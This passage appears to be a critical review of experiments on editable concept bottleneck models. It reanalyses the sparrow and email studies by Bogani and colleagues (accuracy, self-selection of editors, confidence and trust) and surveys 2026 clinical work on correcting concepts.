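| Editable concepts | 83% | 1.65 | 83% | 1.98 |

On the sparrows, people with fixed concepts (p = 0.016) and editable concepts (p = 0.005) did significantly better than people with no support. People who saw only the label did not (p = 0.512).

Editing looked much more useful here. People made 9.62 changes on average, changing 33% of the wrong concept values but only 5% of the right ones. They named the species correctly on 88% of the photographs where they changed something and 79% of those where they didn't (p < 0.001). Thirty of the 86 people in the editable group never changed a concept. Excluding them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

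Most of the benefit of a model came on photographs that it had classified correctly. On these, accuracy was 74% with no support, 85% with the label, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with editable ones. On the photographs that the model got wrong, the editable group scored 60%. Judging from the overall figures, people with no support scored roughly 69%, the label-only group 55% and the fixed-concept group 50%. None of these differences is significant after correction, and only four photographs in the pool had a wrong label. But fixed concepts, which seemed to protect people from wrong labels on the emails, show no sign of doing so here.

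### What the random assignment supports

People made better decisions with the model's help than without it. In both studies, the groups with concepts also scored two or three percentage points above the 80% they would have got by copying the model. The evidence that *editing* concepts helps is much weaker.

The odds ratios differ little between the two studies, although the paper contrasts limited benefits on the emails with clearer ones on the sparrows. Seeing the label helped almost equally in both studies (1.44 and 1.42), and the result was significant only for the emails because the estimate for the sparrows was less precise. When everyone in each group is counted, neither concept group was significantly more accurate overall than the label-only group in either study.

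Comparing the editable group with the fixed-concept group is the fairest test of editing, since both saw the same boxes and definitions. The difference was about one point on the sparrows and none on the emails. If clickable boxes affect only the people who click them, dividing the difference by the share of people who clicked gives the average benefit to those people. For the sparrows, that is (83 − 82) / 0.65, or about 1.5 points, far less than the nine-point gap between photographs with and without changes. This estimate is rough, because the sparrow data are compatible with anything from 30% lower to 65% higher odds of a right answer, so the experiment neither demonstrated a useful benefit nor ruled one out.

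Another problem is that the concept groups' instructions, in explaining the boxes, taught people which features distinguish the species, while the other two groups had only three example photographs of each bird. Some of the advantage of seeing concepts may therefore come from a short lesson in bird identification, which a field guide could provide without any model. Testing a fifth group with the definitions but no model would have shown how much.

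The sparrow study also lost far more participants from some groups than from others. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of 551 people, 196 of whom had failed an attention check. Of these, 130 were in the no-support group and nine were in the editable group, so the researchers dropped nearly 60% of the first group and about 9% of the second. They suspect that people without a model overlooked the checks because they weren't used to reading text on that part of the screen. If those who passed were unusually attentive, the study understates how much the model helped. To even out the groups, the researchers also stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. They report that the results were the same when they analysed only those 400.

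### The people who never clicked

In each study, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never changed one (31 of 87 on the emails and 30 of 86 on the sparrows), although the instructions asked them to adjust any box they disagreed with. The finding that people who edit do better than people who see only the label depends on excluding those who never edited.

The 56 people who edited concepts on the sparrows averaged 86%, which implies an average of about 77% for the 30 who didn't. If editing had no effect and every group contained the same mix of careful people who score 86% and hasty people who score 77%, each group would average 83%. Removing the hasty people from only one group would then raise its average to 86%, an apparent gain of three points.

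Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that those who edited may have been more motivated, but think this is unlikely to explain the whole result because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement on the emails. However, the exclusion raised the odds ratio against no support from 1.65 to 2.04 on the emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 on the sparrows, so the rise on the emails was about two-thirds as large on the log scale the analysis uses. Since people were no more accurate on the emails they edited than on the others, the rise on the emails probably reflects the kind of person who edits, which makes the email study better evidence for self-selection than against it.

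Comparing each person's own answers avoids some of this problem. Among participants who edited at least once, the odds of naming the sparrow correctly were 2.89 times as high on the photographs where they changed a concept as on those where they didn't. A general tendency to be careful can't easily explain that, because the same people gave both sets of answers. But someone who gets a clear view of a striped chest is more likely both to click the box and to recognise the bird. Researchers could settle this by making the boxes editable on a random half of each person's photographs.

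The paper attributes the improvement after the exclusion mainly to people resisting the model's wrong labels. Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on the photographs the model got wrong and from 89% to 91% on those it got right. But because the model was right on eight photographs in ten, the smaller rise contributed more to the total improvement (about 1.6 points, compared with 1.0). Even the people who edited did no better on the model's mistakes than people with no support, which is disappointing if the purpose of corrections is to catch a model's errors.

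### Confidence and trust

The type of support did not significantly affect people's confidence about the emails (p = 0.588). On the sparrows, the median confidence rating was 4 out of 6 with editable concepts and 3 with no support (p = 0.025), and no other pair of groups differed significantly. People with no support gave the lowest rating, meaning a pure guess, to about one photograph in ten, and people with editable concepts did so about half as often.

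Accuracy was also ten points higher, so some of that extra confidence was justified. But the researchers analysed confidence by group, not by whether the answer was right, so the results don't show whether people also became surer of their mistakes.

Participants answered eight questions about trust at the end, and the average score did not differ significantly between the groups with a model in either study. After the researchers excluded people who had never edited, answers to one question differed. People who had edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice (median 3.5 against 4 out of 7 on the emails, and 4 against 5 on the sparrows). Bogani and colleagues suggest that interacting with the concepts partly undermined trust, but sceptical people may also have been more inclined to edit. The system did outperform novices, since the model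 was right on 80% of the items and unaided participants were right on 76% and 73% in the two studies.

A separate analysis, limited to sparrows that the model had classified correctly, tested whether people rejected the right label more often when some of the displayed concepts were wrong. The odds of a right answer fell by 28% for each wrong concept when the concepts were fixed, but rose slightly when people could edit them (odds ratio 1.12 in the text, 1.21 in the table). Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was (p = 0.042).

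This suggests that editing can help even when it doesn't change the label. A person who sees that the model has missed an obvious striped chest may well dismiss its answer. If they can click the box and see that the label stays the same, they have a reason to keep trusting the answer. The analysis was exploratory, and no photograph in it had more than two wrong concepts, so a new experiment would have to confirm the idea.

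### Hard tasks and clear concepts

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are more likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and when people actively use the controls. The evidence for the first two conditions comes from comparing the sparrow task with the email task, while the evidence for the third depends on the self-selected comparison above.

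People felt less sure about the sparrows. They gave the highest confidence rating to 12% of them, compared with 25% of the emails, although unaided accuracy was nearly the same. The bird concepts were also clearer. When two of the researchers independently marked the concepts in every item, they agreed on 90% of the values for the sparrows and 74% for the emails. But because the sparrows were less familiar and also easier to describe, the two studies can't show which difference mattered. Separating them would require testing an unfamiliar task with debatable concepts and a familiar one with clear concepts.

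The two models also differed in how much they could gain from corrections. When the researchers entered the dataset's concept values for the whole test set, the email model got about 93% of labels right, compared with 92.3% when it used its own concept predictions. The bird model went from 81.4% to 100%, which is to be expected because the researchers had picked six concepts on which CUB's labels for the two species differ. Anyone relying on an ordinary oracle test would therefore have expected corrections to do little for the email model, whatever people thought of the concepts.

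People were also in a better position to correct the bird detector. The published precision and recall figures imply that the email detector matched about 90% of the dataset's concept values. The researchers agreed with each other on only 74% of the yes-or-no answers for emails, so their average accuracy could be at most 87%, because one of them must be wrong each time they disagree. Even they would probably have made the email concepts less accurate by overwriting all of them. The bird detector matched only about 61% of the values in its test photographs, while the researchers' 90% agreement on birds allows an average accuracy of up to 95%. These detector figures cover the full test sets, and the photographs in the experiment had fewer errors, but the gap is large. Being "easy to identify" may matter mostly because it makes people more accurate than the detector, which a developer could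 check before running a trial.

The researchers in the bird study renamed some of CUB's concepts for participants, and two of the new names describe different features, which makes it harder to judge how clear the concepts were. The detector behind "warm-coloured eyebrow" had learned to recognise a buff nape (the back of the neck), and the one behind "crested head" had learned to recognise a brown crown. A person who corrected "crested head" was therefore judging a different feature from the one the detector had learned. This probably did little harm to the labels, because the label predictor needs only a value that separates the two species. But some of the apparent detection errors, and some of the corrections, may come from the new names.

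### Why the sliders seemed to do less

The contrast with *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* is smaller than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In its blackjack experiment, too, seeing concepts appeared to help, and being able to change them had no detectable further benefit. The main difference is that people who edited concepts did clearly better on the sparrow task, and several features of the design could have contributed to that.

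The sparrow model had six concepts, all on one screen, while the skin model had 22 in a scrollable list. The sparrow model's boxes had two states, so every click was a complete answer. Bogani and colleagues argue that the earlier sliders suited yes-or-no concepts poorly, because a person has to work out what a half-present concept means. A second click on a box restored the original value exactly, so people could try a change and then undo it.

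Participants also knew in advance what a click would do. The instructions said which species each concept pointed to, and the model was linear, so a concept always pushed the label in the same direction. The skin model's label predictor had two layers, so the effect of one concept could depend on the others. The sparrow study largely removed the mismatch between people's reasoning and the model's, which the earlier paper gave as the explanation for its results. It is therefore a good test of editing under favourable conditions, but a dermatologist working with dozens of signs would not have the same advantage.

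The participants also differed in experience. The doctors could already diagnose skin disease from photographs, but most people on Prolific have presumably never had to identify a Le Conte's sparrow. Every sparrow participant saw exactly two wrong labels, while players with the accurate blackjack model saw hardly any. Each group here had at least 85 people, compared with 13 in each blackjack group.

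### Clinicians in the 2026 studies

Trials in which clinicians correct concepts for individual patients are hard to find in the 2026 literature. The nearest is a study by Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. They tested AICare, a system that estimates risks from patients' records over time, with 16 clinicians who treat kidney disease or care for pregnant women. The clinicians could see which factors had influenced a prediction and examine each factor's history, but none of AICare's four main components is for correcting a value.

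The clinicians reported less mental effort with AICare than in the baseline condition (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), but their accuracy was about the same. Senior clinicians examined the data more actively and took slightly longer, looking for reasons to doubt the prediction. Junior clinicians interacted less and used the system to structure their analysis. Zhu and colleagues interpret both behaviors as ways of building trust through checking. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is worrying in medicine, and a sample of 16 is too small to rule out a modest change in accuracy in either direction.

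Other papers describe tests as clinical correction even though no clinicians took part. *NeRD* (2026) presents a model that generates written reasoning about skin images. In its experiment "Clinician Intervention on Reasoning Concepts", a program replaced wrong concept statements with the dataset's own, and the model then diagnosed the image again. Accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per image.

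The program intervened only when both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong, which a clinician couldn't know in advance. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 395 images. If that is the right size, perfect corrections fixed about 20 of the 73 diagnoses they were applied to. Ma and Gilhuijs likewise describe their oracle test on cancer images as an idealised version of working with a clinician.

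Experts took part in two other projects, but the corrections applied to the whole model. CLEAR is a chest X-ray model that bases its predictions on phrases from radiology reports. According to Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected that its explanations were "conceptual rather than actionable". In response, the researchers removed concepts related to atelectasis from the model's test for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest, and its AUC rose from 0.727 to 0.784. They call this a physician-in-the-loop workflow. Separately, three radiologists rated how relevant CLEAR's concepts were to each disease and judged 89.8% of the top-ranked concepts relevant, but they did not correct any patient's prediction.

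Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, have people identify concepts that a model shouldn't rely on, then retrain the model to depend on them less. They tested the method with feedback from both real experts and automated sources, and report that it did better than earlier retraining methods. Making this kind of correction requires knowing which features matter for a disease in general, which is a different skill from spotting a faint bone spur on one patient's X-ray. A mistaken correction would also affect every later patient, not just one.
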